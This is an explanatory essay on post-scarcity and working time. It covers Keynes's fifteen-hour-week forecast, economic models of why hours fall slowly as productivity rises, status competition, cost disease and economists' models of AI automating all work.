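# Post-scarcity and working time: does rising productivity mean people need to work less?

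## Three questions behind the claim that people could work less

Labour productivity, the output an economy gets from an hour of work, has risen severalfold in the industrial countries since 1930, and economists, engineers and social reformers have long concluded that people could therefore work much less. "Post-scarcity" is the extreme case of this idea, a condition in which a society can supply most of the goods people need to everyone with very little human labour. Most writers on post-scarcity accept that some things, such as land with a view of the sea, would still be scarce. "Post-work" is the view that paid work should no longer be the centre of life or the condition of having an income. People can hold this view even if they think abundance is far off, and those who think it is near may still want everyone to have a job.

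### Hours needed, hours worked, hours wasted

The claim that people could work less conflates three quantities. The first is necessary labour, the hours a society must work, with its existing methods, to supply a stated standard of living. The second is the hours people actually work. The third is the portion of those hours, if any, that produces nothing useful.

The American record since 1973 shows how far hours worked can exceed hours needed. Using US national accounts, Stella (2026) calculates in *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?*, a blog essay based on a paper she co-wrote, that an hour of work in American business now produces two and a half times what it did in 1973. Sixteen hours therefore produce what forty did then. Yet Americans worked 10 per cent more business hours per head of population in 2024 than in 1973. The sixteen-hour figure estimates only the labour needed to match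 what businesses produced in 1973. The other twenty-four hours went into additional output, and productivity figures cannot show whether that output was worth having.

Labour can also be wasted on goods that the statistics count as useful output. Luzzati, Proctor and D'Alessandro (2026) suggest in *Stop Premature Obsolescence* that shorter product lifespans have offset much of the technical progress of the past century. Suppose a washing machine lasts five years when it could have lasted ten. The household buys two machines for the same ten years of clean clothes, and the factory uses about twice the labour. About half of that labour is wasted if the standard of living is measured in clean clothes, but all of it counts as necessary if the measure is washing machines. The paper's results come from a model of a stylised three-sector economy, so they bear more on how longer-lasting goods could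 affect working time than on how much labour short-lived goods waste now. Hours may also be wasted in jobs that the people doing them think are pointless, which the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs".

Figures for working time usually cover only paid work. Unpaid work, such as cooking, cleaning and looking after children, is also needed to maintain a standard of living, and leaving it out can be badly misleading. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts 2021) gives US averages for people aged 25 to 54. In 1930 men did 44.7 hours of paid work a week and 5.8 hours of unpaid work at home, while women did 10.1 and 45.9. By 1970 the men's figures were 40.1 and 12.0 and the women's 15.7 and 39.1. Men's paid work fell by nearly five hours, but for an average man and an average woman combined, paid work rose from 54.8 hours to 55.8 and unpaid work fell from 51.7 to 51.1. Their total work was about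 the same after four decades of rising productivity, though men did more of the unpaid work and women more of the paid work than before.

Karl Marx's term "socially necessary labour time" has a narrower meaning than necessary labour. In *Capital* (1867), it is the time needed to make a commodity under the conditions normal in a society, with average skill and effort. In Marx's example, the labour needed to weave a given amount of yarn into cloth fell by roughly half when English mills brought in power looms. A hand-loom weaver took as long as before, but an hour of his work now counted as only half an hour in the value of the cloth. The concept is part of a theory of what individual commodities are worth, so it applies equally to a yacht and a loaf of bread, regardless of how many of either people ought to have. Necessary labour in the wider sense is the total hours needed to produce everything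 in a chosen standard of living, so it depends on that standard as well as on the methods of production. Marx came closer to this sense in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, where he imagined a society that would cut its necessary labour to a minimum and leave everyone time for art and science.

### Keynes's forecast

Much of the modern argument goes back to a short essay by John Maynard Keynes, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which he first gave as a talk in 1928 and reworked after the Depression had begun. Keynes set the slump aside and asked what economic life would be like in a hundred years. He reckoned that if capital grew by 2 per cent a year, the world would have seven and a half times as much of it after a century. Technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year even in Europe, and he expected population to grow more slowly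 than before. He concluded that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high by 2030, which requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He expected "technological unemployment", as people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, but he thought it would be temporary. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, he thought humanity might solve its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years.

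An obvious objection is that people always want more. Keynes answered by dividing needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of those around them, and relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above other people. He allowed that relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people could satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, meaning that they would then prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer.

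Several of the economists whose replies Pecchi and Piga collected in *Revisiting Keynes* (2008) doubt that the line between absolute and relative needs is fixed. Jean-Paul Fitoussi points out that meeting absolute needs is part of belonging to a society, so those needs change as the society does. The need for medical care, an example from Axel Leijonhufvud and from Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, grows with technology and seems to have no limit. Robert Frank argues that the people around us shape our idea of good quality even when we have no wish to outdo them. If they are right, the hours needed to supply "enough" will fall more slowly than productivity rises, because the standard for "enough" rises too. Keynes's division still distinguishes between motives, but it is much less useful for predicting when people will have enough.

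Keynes's fifteen-hour week was a guess at how much work people would want, not a calculation from his growth figures. He thought that habit, "the old Adam", would leave most people discontented without some work, so he proposed sharing out what remained as widely as possible. Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, he thought, would be enough to satisfy them. He also estimated that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacture might need a quarter of the effort they then took. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, reads the quarter as a forecast for work in general, but Keynes confined it to those three sectors and gave no figure for services.

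People disagree about whether he meant the fifteen hours for 2030 at all. Crafts and Friedman take it that he did. Bibow (2024), in his own *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, notes that the passage opens with the words "for many ages to come" and concludes that Keynes had a gradual process in mind, with no fifteen-hour norm by any fixed date. The wording favours Bibow. Still, Keynes plainly expected people to have turned a good part of their new wealth into free time by now, and he was far from alone. The engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller made similar forecasts, according to The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?*

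Output has grown as Keynes predicted, but people still work far more than fifteen hours a week. Stella calculates that output per person in the United States in 2024 was 7.8 times its 1930 level, and Crafts puts British output per person in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level. A fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year, but according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), average annual hours per worker in the countries the OECD covers ranged from about 1,330 to over 2,200 in 2024. Crafts adds that, over their whole lives and counting longer retirement, British men have gained more time away from paid work than Keynes would probably have predicted.

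Friedman qualifies the half of Keynes's forecast that came true. Keynes never defined "the standard of life", and output per person overstates it. Replacing worn-out and obsolete capital took just under 10 per cent of US output in 1929 and just under 16 per cent in 2013, and people cannot consume that share. Inequality matters more. If the median American family's income had grown for a century at its 1947 to 2012 pace, it would have risen only about three and a half times, short of Keynes's lower bound. At the pace since 1973, it would rise by less than a third. Friedman thinks the working week stopped shrinking mainly because most families never became as rich as Keynes had forecast. Median income growth did slow in the early 1970s, about when the American working week levelled off, but this timing is only suggestive evidence.

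### The arithmetic and what it leaves out

An identity, true by definition, connects all these figures:

hours worked = output ÷ labour productivity

Simple arithmetic shows whether Keynes's forecasts of wealth and leisure fit together. Crafts puts the British working week at about 48 hours in 1931. If output per hour rises eightfold and the same share of people have jobs, people become eight times as rich at unchanged hours, but only about two and a half times as rich at fifteen hours a week. To be eight times as rich on fifteen hours, they would need output per hour to rise about twenty-six times, or 3.3 per cent a year for a century. People are as rich as they are partly because they kept working, so the usual verdict that Keynes was right about the wealth and wrong about the leisure treats what is largely one result as two. Stella's claim that he was "right about both" has a similar weakness,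 because her sixteen hours would produce the output of 1973, not today's.

The economist Dean Baker applied the identity to AI. He doubts that AI will bring a productivity boom, but in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, Baker (2026) argues that a boom need not destroy jobs, because working hours can fall instead. He starts with 150 million American workers at 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total. If productivity rose by a third over ten years, he writes, the country could produce the same output in 180 billion hours, or 1,200 hours per worker.

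The division is wrong. When productivity rises by a third, the same output takes three-quarters of the hours, which is 202.5 billion, or 1,350 per worker. Baker seems to have cut the hours by a third, which would require a productivity gain of 50 per cent. A percentage gain in productivity always reduces the hours needed by a smaller percentage. The table below shows several cases for his 150 million workers. Its last column assumes productivity growth of 3 per cent a year, which *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (Baker, 2026) gives as roughly the American rate from 1947 to 1973.

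| Rise in productivity | Total hours for the same output | Hours per worker per year | Years needed at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 billion | 1,800 | 0 |
| One third | 202.5 billion | 1,350 | about 10 |
| One half | 180 billion | 1,200 | about 14 |
| 131% | 117 billion | 780 (fifteen hours a week) | about 28 |

At the corrected figure of 1,350 hours a year, Baker's thirty-hour week would leave seven weeks off rather than the twelve he imagined. This does little harm to his argument, since Germans already work almost exactly that much (he gives 1,330 hours) and Germany is a rich country.

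The total also does not determine who would work the remaining hours. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Fortune (2026), observes that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week are arithmetically the same, since each removes two-fifths of the hours. The three-day week spreads the loss evenly, while unemployment puts it all on people who then have no wage.

More important for the dispute, Baker's calculation holds output fixed. It gives the hours Americans would have to work ten years from now if they wanted only as much as they produce today. If they wanted a sixth more, hours would fall only to 1,575 each, and if they wanted a third more, hours would not fall at all. A writer for Econlib, an economics website, expects something like this from generative AI. The writer argues that richer people have always used some of the time they saved to satisfy new desires, and will keep working to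 do so. Baker attributes the long American work year to business interests that blocked shorter hours while other countries adopted them. The identity is consistent with both of these rival explanations for rising output, the Econlib writer's based on what people want and Baker's on who has the power to decide.

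## Why richer people may choose more goods over more free time

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour for a 40-hour week, and her hourly pay doubles. She could now earn her old $800 in 20 hours. She can afford more of whatever she likes, including time off, and economists call the resulting tendency to work less the income effect. But each hour off now costs her $40 in lost pay instead of $20, and the resulting tendency to work more is called the substitution effect. If the two effects cancel out, she keeps working 40 hours and spends all the extra pay on goods. The same two effects apply across a whole society to the extent that rising productivity raises hourly pay.

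The economist Lionel Robbins showed in 1930, the year of Keynes's essay, that higher pay can lead people to work either more or fewer hours. Becker and Rayo, in a passage that Econlib quotes, think Keynes took the English gentlemen of his day as a guide to everyone's future. Those men lived off land and financial assets, so more wealth did not make an hour of their time worth more. They felt an income effect and almost no substitution effect, while people who live by their earnings feel both. According to the labour economist Richard Freeman, in *Why Do We work More than Keynes Expected?*, until late in the twentieth century most economists, like Keynes, expected the income effect to outweigh the substitution effect.

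### Tastes that keep hours constant

One common assumption makes the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose the worker spends all she earns and her satisfaction is

satisfaction = log(wh) − ψh²/2

where w is her hourly pay, h is her weekly hours and ψ measures how much she dislikes work. The logarithm means that every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The last term makes each further hour more tiring than the one before.

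Since log(wh) equals log w + log h, an extra hour of work adds 1/h to her satisfaction through higher income and subtracts ψh through the work itself. She works until the two are equal, at h = 1/√ψ. Her pay doesn't affect this choice, because log w is the same however long she works. If ψ is 1/1,600, she works 40 hours whether she earns $20, $40 or $2,000 an hour. A different formula for how work reduces her satisfaction could change the number of hours, but her hours still wouldn't depend on her pay. Macroeconomists have mostly assumed preferences with this property, because hours per person in the United States have shown no clear trend since the Second World War.

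### Tastes that make hours fall slowly

Over a longer period and across more countries, hours per person have fallen by a little under half a per cent a year. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, asked what unchanging tastes could produce such a fall. The income effect has to be slightly stronger than the substitution effect, so an extra dollar must lose more than half its value when income doubles. Suppose its value is proportional to 1/cˢ, where c is the worker's spending and s = 1 is the logarithmic case. With the same assumption as before about how burdensome work hours are, her chosen hours are proportional to pay raised to the power −(s − 1)/(s + 1). If s is 1.6, the power is about −0.23 and a doubling of pay cuts her week from 40 hours to 34.

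Boppart and Krusell prove a general version of this. They describe the only family of stable tastes under which productivity growth at a constant rate leads people to raise their consumption and cut their hours at constant rates too. If γ is the factor by which productivity grows each year, then every year

hours change by the factor γ^(−ν)

consumption changes by the factor γ^(1−ν)

where ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how far the income effect exceeds the substitution effect. When ν is zero, hours stay constant, as in the logarithmic case. Boppart and Krusell themselves take growth of 2 per cent and a fall in hours of 0.4 per cent as rough averages, which gives a ν of about 0.2. The fall of 0.45 per cent a year that they find in nine rich countries since 1950 gives about 0.23.

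At that rate, a 40-hour week would shrink to about 25.5 hours after a century and would take about 218 years to reach the 15 hours Keynes predicted. After the first century, productivity would be 7.2 times as high and consumption about 4.6 times as high, so people would take most of the gain as goods rather than free time. On this view, Keynes was right that hours would fall but far too optimistic about how fast. Starting from 40 hours is a simplification, because the 0.45 per cent figure is for hours per person of working age, including people without jobs.

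The theory fits the long record partly because Boppart and Krusell chose ν to fit it. In one independent check, Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante estimated American households' tastes from data on individuals, and their figures imply a ν of 0.184. Other evidence on individuals conflicts with the theory. If the income effect is stronger, well-paid people should work less than badly paid people, but Freeman reports that the best-paid Americans now work the longest hours, a reversal of the old pattern. Boppart and Krusell accept that this would be hard to explain, and suggest that high pay may often be a temporary opportunity that people rush to use, or that people who mind work less also end up earning more.

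Their formula also leaves open whether weeks get shorter or fewer people work. Most jobs require a minimum number of hours, so in *Labor Supply in the Future* (2017), Krusell, Olsson and Boppart expect a shrinking share of people to have jobs at all. They projected American hours to 2060 in a talk with the same title as the earlier paper, *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2017). In their main scenario, women with young children stop working first. That detail deserves little weight because, to reproduce the past rise in women's employment, they had to assume that the burden of working was about five and a half times as heavy for women in the 1960s as in 2008, and the projection holds the burden constant after that. In their later model, *Labor supply when productivity keeps growing* (2023), hours still fall towards zero, but the way people divide the remaining work barely changes.

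### Where the wants come from

All these formulas take people's tastes as given. Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people largely copy their tastes from the rich, who set the standard of a decent life for everyone below them. In a modern city, people copy the spending of the rich more than their leisure because most of those who judge them are strangers, who can see their clothes but not their free time. *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours* (Bowles and Park, 2002) builds a model of working time on Veblen's idea, in which people get satisfaction from their own spending minus a fraction v (for Veblen) of what some richer group spends.

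As a hypothetical example, suppose a worker has 100 waking hours a week to divide between work and leisure, and would choose to work 40 of them if she didn't compare herself with anyone. Suppose also that v is 0.1 and that the richer group spends as much as she would earn in 100 hours. In one version of the model, she now works 46 hours. If the rich double their spending while her pay stays the same, she works 52. If her pay doubles too, she goes back to 46. Her hours therefore rise when the spending of the rich grows faster than her pay, but growth that raises both in proportion has no effect on them.

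Bowles and Park tested whether people work longer where earnings are more unequal, using data from ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998. They measured inequality as the ratio of earnings at the 90th percentile to median earnings, and allowed for fixed differences between countries. Where the ratio was higher by a typical amount, people worked about 3.4 per cent more hours a year. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that inequality explains 59 per cent of the gap in hours between the United States and Sweden in 1992. But Bowles and Park could not rule out that some other change drove both inequality and hours. Bell and Freeman explain the same pattern differently. They argue that working longer helps people move up the pay scale, and that each step up is worth more where pay is more unequal. Bowles and Park doubt that this accounts for their result, though they admit that the data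 may never separate the two explanations.

Growth cannot multiply positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than other people. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch included in this class things that are scarce by nature or by social convention and things that crowding spoils, such as a quiet suburb. He argued in the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that such goods matter more as societies get richer, and that extra output does less and less to give people what they want. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, gives the examples of a place at Harvard and a holiday home in the Hamptons, an expensive stretch of coast near New York. He accepts that the supply of some goods is limited but thinks Hirsch drew needlessly gloomy conclusions from this.

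Status cannot explain everything people buy. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, an essay on Columbia University's economics site that shares its title with Keynes's, gives the example of health care, which takes a growing share of spending and which few people buy for status. New goods can also make free time more attractive. In the model of *Endogenous Working Hours Overlapping Generations and Balanced Neoclassical Growth* (2023), technical progress raises wages and also supplies new things to enjoy outside work, so people value their leisure more and hours fall. In the growth model of Hart's *Working hours, status consumption, and optimal taxation* (2021), by contrast, the desire for status goods gives people a reason to work that grows stronger as productivity rises, which would slow the fall in hours as a country gets richer.

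### Galbraith and Hayek

In *The Affluent Society*, first published in 1958, John Kenneth Galbraith (1998) attacked the idea that people work long hours because they need what they produce. Economists accept that the more bread people have, the less another loaf is worth to them. Galbraith reasoned that because people buy the most important things first, the things they add later must be less urgent. He complained that economists had avoided this conclusion by refusing to compare a person's satisfactions at different dates. They would not say that a second car mattered less to someone today than a dry roof had mattered when that person was poor.

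Galbraith's main argument was that as a society gets richer, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, which he called the "dependence effect". Some wants spread by example, as when one family's new car makes the neighbours want one. Producers create others through advertising, on which American firms spent about $110 billion in 1987. He pointed out that hungry people don't need advertising to make them want food. In his view, wants can justify production only if they exist independently of it, and he compared praising production for meeting the wants it creates to applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. He concluded that welfare may be no greater at a high level of output than at a lower one.

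In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), a reply to Galbraith, Friedrich Hayek agreed that people would not want most of the things they buy if nobody made them, but denied that this makes those wants worthless. He thought innate wants probably go no further than food, shelter and sex. Readers acquired a taste for Jane Austen only because her novels existed, and if learned wants are worthless, so is all of culture. Hayek also thought that Galbraith blurred the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Each producer tries to persuade consumers, but so do all the others, and consumers choose among them partly by what friends and neighbours have liked.

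Hayek is right that the origin of a want does not settle how much it matters, and Galbraith's argument needed it to. Hayek's defence is weaker against the claim that welfare may stay the same, because people can learn a want from others without being better off for it. A reader who discovers Austen has gained something, but someone who learns from an advertisement to feel ashamed of a three-year-old phone, and works extra hours to replace it, may be no better off than before. The two writers disagree about how much modern spending is like the novel and how much is like the phone, and neither measured it. Galbraith also wanted the resources to go to public services more than to free time, so his argument does not directly support a shorter week.

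### Work for its own sake

People may work some of their hours for reasons other than wanting goods. Freeman distinguishes the last hour of the working week from earlier ones. When people stop working, they must value an hour off more than another hour at work, pay aside, or they would keep working for free. For earlier hours, they may prefer being at work to being at home even without a wage. Many people meet friends and partners at work, and unemployment makes people unhappier than the loss of income alone would.

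Freeman thinks many people would want to work more than Keynes's fifteen hours a week in almost any circumstances, though he does not estimate how many hours they would choose. On this view, they would keep working more than fifteen hours however much productivity rose, and would not be giving anything up by doing so.

### A choice or a race

Long hours are a free choice if one person's work does not make other people worse off. This condition holds in Boppart and Krusell's theory, where each household works until the pay from another hour is no longer worth the lost free time, and a law to shorten the week would only move people away from what they prefer. They add that over long periods laws and unions must respond to people's preferences, so countries have short hours because their people wanted them. Hayek also describes people as choosing freely among options that others have shown them.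 People who work for companionship or a sense of purpose are making a choice too.

Emulation and positional goods lead people to work long hours to keep up with or outbid each other. Suppose a hundred families bid for ten houses with a sea view. If every family worked a tenth less and bid a tenth less, the same ten would get the houses and all hundred would have more free time. They would also produce fewer ordinary goods, so they would gain only from cutting the hours they had worked to outbid each other. If only one of the ten cut back, it would lose its house. Freeman describes a similar contest inside firms that promote the best performer. Everyone has a reason to stay an hour longer than their colleagues, though longer hours don't create more promotions. He does not want to slow this contest, because he thinks hard work is how humanity defeats ignorance and disease.

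In Bowles and Park's model, working less does not automatically benefit everyone. The richest group copies nobody, so it loses nothing extra by working long hours, while its spending raises the standard that everyone below tries to reach. Bowles and Park show that a flat consumption tax cannot correct this, but a progressive one can, as can a subsidy for the leisure of the rich.

On Galbraith's account, production creates some of the wants it satisfies. If a whole society produced less, its people would also want less, so they could slow down and lose little. An individual slowing down alone would find this harder, because neighbours and advertisements would still make them want more.

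Surveys of whether people are content with their hours do not settle which account is right. Bowles and Park cite surveys in which most workers preferred their current mix of pay and hours, and most in the European Community would rather have had more pay than shorter hours. But people answer such surveys about their own week, with everyone else's unchanged, and a family trying to outbid others for a sea view would give the same answer.

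The race theory predicts that people work less where they can cut their hours together. Naked Capitalism's *Getting Out of the Rat Race* (2022) summarises a study of 17 European countries and the United States from 1983 to 2019, which linked shorter hours to coordinated wage bargaining, lower inequality and strong public services. The link with bargaining fits this prediction, though countries whose people value leisure may also be the ones that build strong unions. Foreign competition can also limit how far workers can cut their hours together. In 2006, according to Freeman, the union IG Metall agreed to lengthen Volkswagen's week in Germany from 29 hours to 33 or 34 without extra pay, because the company would otherwise have moved work to cheaper countries.

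### If productivity jumped

The accounts differ most when productivity rises suddenly, and much depends on who gets the gains. In the table's first case, everyone's hourly pay doubles. In the second, the rich double their spending and everyone else's pay stays the same.

| Account | Everyone's pay doubles | Only the rich gain |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic tastes | 40 hours, as before | 40 hours, as before |
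| Boppart and Krusell, ν = 0.23 | 40 hours fall to 34 | 40 hours, as before |
| Bowles and Park, invented numbers | 46 hours, as before | 46 hours rise to 52 |
| Positional goods | Prices of scarce places rise with incomes, so people work as long to compete for them | Other people work more to keep up or drop out of the bidding |
| Galbraith | Little change, if new wants keep pace with output | Hours may rise, as people copy the rich |
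| Freeman on work for its own sake | Any fall stops at the hours people would work anyway | No change |

Under Boppart and Krusell's formula, a tenfold rise in productivity would cut a 40-hour week to about 24 hours, and reaching the fifteen-hour week would take a rise of roughly seventyfold. The formula describes where people settle in the long run, so it cannot show how fast they would adjust.

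Boppart and Krusell also assume that wages rise along with productivity. If AI or other machines raised output without raising hourly pay, and people received the gains as dividends or government payments, most of them would experience an income effect but no substitution effect, like Keynes's gentlemen. The worker with logarithmic tastes, whose hours don't change when her wage does, would cut her week from 40 hours to about 25 if she began to receive an unearned income as large as her old pay. This is only an illustration, and studies of lottery winners have found both weaker and stronger responses.

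Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, show how much a forecast can depend on assumptions about tastes. In their model, AI computing becomes 50 per cent more efficient and starting a new project takes founders less effort. Fifteen years later, paid hours are 2.31 per cent higher with no income effect, 0.27 per cent higher with a moderate one and 0.57 per cent lower with logarithmic tastes. The simple formula gives no change in the logarithmic case, but hours fall in the model because households also own the firms and their consumption rises faster than their wages.

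Esposito and Zhang's preferred case, the moderate one, is hard to reconcile with history. In Boppart and Krusell's formula, it corresponds to a ν of about −0.15, so productivity growth of 2 per cent a year would have raised hours by about 0.3 per cent a year. In most rich countries, hours have instead fallen by more than 0.3 per cent a year over the long run. That fall requires an income effect stronger than the logarithmic one. Esposito and Zhang report no such case, so their results probably lean towards longer hours.

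## Whether automation can end scarcity

The theories so far concern what people do with rising productivity. How far productivity can cut necessary labour also depends on which goods and services machines can make cheap, and how much of what people want is among them.

### Scarcity and shortage

Economists call something scarce when people would use more of it than there is if it were free, so that using it for one purpose means giving up another. Bread is scarce in this sense even where nobody goes hungry, because the bakers, ovens and electricity could be making something else. In everyday speech scarcity means shortage, and claims about post-scarcity often mix the two senses. Automation could end shortages of most manufactured goods and still leave people choosing between competing uses of land, energy and human time.

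AI encourages this slide because it can make some things almost free. Once a firm has trained an AI model, as Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy*, it can often serve millions of users at very little extra cost. But a low price per unit does not amount to abundance, because people may respond by buying far more. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works this out for a model economy with an automated good that keeps getting cheaper, a good in fixed supply, such as land, and a general resource that people can either consume or turn into the automated good. After buying the automated good, people divide the rest of their money between land and the general resource in fixed proportions. It follows that

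total rent on land = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

where M is the stock of the general resource, q is the price of the automated good, X is the quantity people buy, and β/γ measures how much they value land relative to the general resource.

Suppose M is 100, β/γ is 1 and people spend 40 on the automated good, so rents are 60. Then its price halves. If people buy the same quantity, they spend 20 on it and rents rise to 80. If they buy twice as much, rents stay at 60, and if they buy three times as much, rents fall to 40. Song counts the automated good as abundant only if spending on it shrinks towards zero, in which case rents rise towards their maximum of 100, so land becomes more expensive because machine-made goods have become abundant. Song has no data, and the result depends heavily on the fixed proportions, but the model shows why cheap goods and expensive housing could arrive together.

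Computing power can be scarce in the same way as land, but only while it limits output. In Song's model, a fixed stock of chips earns less and less if better software lets it meet demand with fewer other resources, but it keeps earning rent if people still want more than it can deliver.

### Cost disease

Services such as nursing and teaching pose a different difficulty because they consist mainly of someone's time. Cost disease, a term associated with the economist William Baumol, is the rise in the relative cost of services whose productivity grows slowly.

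Suppose a household's needs take 40 hours of work a week, 20 to make goods and 20 to provide care. Over fifty years, output per hour grows by 3 per cent a year in goods but not at all in care. Goods productivity ends up 4.4 times as high, so the same goods take 4.6 hours. Care still takes 20, which brings the total to 24.6 hours. If people also want twice as much care, the total is 44.6 hours, more than the original 40.

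Faster productivity growth in factories would do little to reduce working time. If goods productivity grew by 6 per cent a year instead of 3, the original basket would still take 21.1 hours, and no rate of goods productivity growth could bring it below 20. If goods productivity grew by 3 per cent and care productivity by 1 per cent a year, the basket would take about 17 hours.

Care also gets more expensive relative to goods, because care workers' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay to keep them from leaving for the factories. The price of an hour of care, measured in goods, rises to 4.4 times its old level, and care's share of the basket's cost rises from half to 81 per cent. The society can still have more of everything, so "disease" is a misleading word for this. If people kept working 40 hours, they could have the same goods as before and 77 per cent more care.

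History suggests that people want more services as they get richer. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas notes that about 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Farm prices fell, people could eat only so much, and workers moved into factories and later into services. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that more than three-quarters of such shifts happen because richer people want different things, and only about a quarter because relative prices change. People in the worked case would therefore probably not buy the same basket after fifty years.

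The calculation depends on care productivity staying constant. It might stay constant because nobody knows how to build a machine that can nurse or teach, or because people want a person to do these jobs. AI could remove the first obstacle, and some economists have tried to work out what would happen if it removed every technical obstacle to automation.

### If computing power could do every kind of work

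*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do every kind of work, each with some finite amount of computing. Restrepo defines this as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it includes physical work, with computers controlling the machinery. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit, that doubling every input doubles output, and that competition sets the pay of workers and computers equal to what they add to output.

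Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output can't grow without limit unless the amount of bottleneck work does too, or each extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include growing food, producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming unaffordable. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples. All these examples are only illustrations, since the boundary would depend on what future people want.

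Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. If an essential task were left to people, it would become more valuable as growing computing power expanded everything else, until it was worth using computers to do it. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so people may keep doing some of it permanently.

The value of the computing needed to replace a worker then limits her wage. Suppose that copying an hour of an engineer's work takes 1,000 units of computing, and that each unit could otherwise add five cents to output. An hour of her work saves $50 of computing, so she earns $50. If the stock of computers grows a hundredfold, output grows about a hundredfold and she still earns $50. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would replace them. If AI also takes over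 scientific research, output grows even faster.

Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing, workers can receive at most half of all income when machines supply another 100 units, a tenth when machines supply 900 and a hundredth when they supply 9,900. By Restrepo's figures, this limit may be a long way off. He puts present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. A billion brains would then have at least 10,000 times the computers' capacity. The limit would be much closer if AI could do people's work with far less computation than a brain uses.

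Restrepo proves that total wages still end up higher than in an economy without AI. If a small group of workers moved into a zone with no AI, they would produce as people did before. Competition already allocates resources in a way that maximizes output, so the group can't produce more in the zone than it was adding outside. Since competitive wages equal what workers add to output, the group's wages outside must be at least as high as they were before AI.

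Restrepo's proof compares total wages with those in an economy without computing, so it does not rule out a fall from today's level or losses for many individual workers. It also assumes that skill and computing are the only scarce inputs. If production needs land or energy, the AI-free zone has to compete for them with a far richer economy outside. Restrepo accepts this but replies that AI should also expand the supply of such inputs. He adds that wages and land rents together would rise in any case, though that would do little for workers who own no land.

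In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that rare minerals, space and energy could limit growth however clever the machines are. They add that assuming that doubling the inputs doubles the benefit rules out positional goods and the possibility that people have enough of something. Some work may also have no machine equivalent, such as sport, where people partly value the athlete's struggle. They do not think this last point undermines Restrepo's main result, because machines need to do only enough kinds of work to keep output rising.

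They also doubt that computing will become plentiful soon, but part of their evidence is out of date. They cite a best AI score of 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, compared with a human average of 62. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Their argument about cost is stronger. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has lately fallen about thirteenfold a year. But that doesn't include the cost of fitting a camera system to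 a particular bakery or warehouse.

Restrepo concludes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world output would hardly change. People would then need to do almost no work to have any standard of living that machines can supply. They might still want to work for the $50 an hour, but his model does not show how many hours they would work, because he fixes the supply of human skill in advance.

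### When automation can pay for itself

Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask who pays for it. In their model, machines, people and "artificial labour" produce everything together. Artificial labour does the work of people, but its owners can buy more of it, as they can with machines. Workers and owners each save a fixed fraction of their income, and these savings pay to maintain the machines and automate more tasks.

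Automation can shrink the wages that help pay for it. "Automation breakaway" is the point at which the savings of those who own the machines and AI are enough to pay for continued automation without workers' savings. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year, of which owners receive $400 billion and workers $600 billion. If owners save half their income and workers save a twentieth, owners save $200 billion and workers $30 billion. Continued automation that costs $220 billion a year therefore still needs workers' savings. If firms then automate more tasks, so that owners receive $460 billion and workers $520 billion, owners save $230 billion, which covers the same $220 billion cost.

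Total output in this example has fallen from $1,000 billion to $980 billion. Edhan and Hellman prove that automation can move closer to paying for itself while making the economy less productive, because it shifts income to people whose savings finance it. So continued advances in automation would not show that it was making a society richer.

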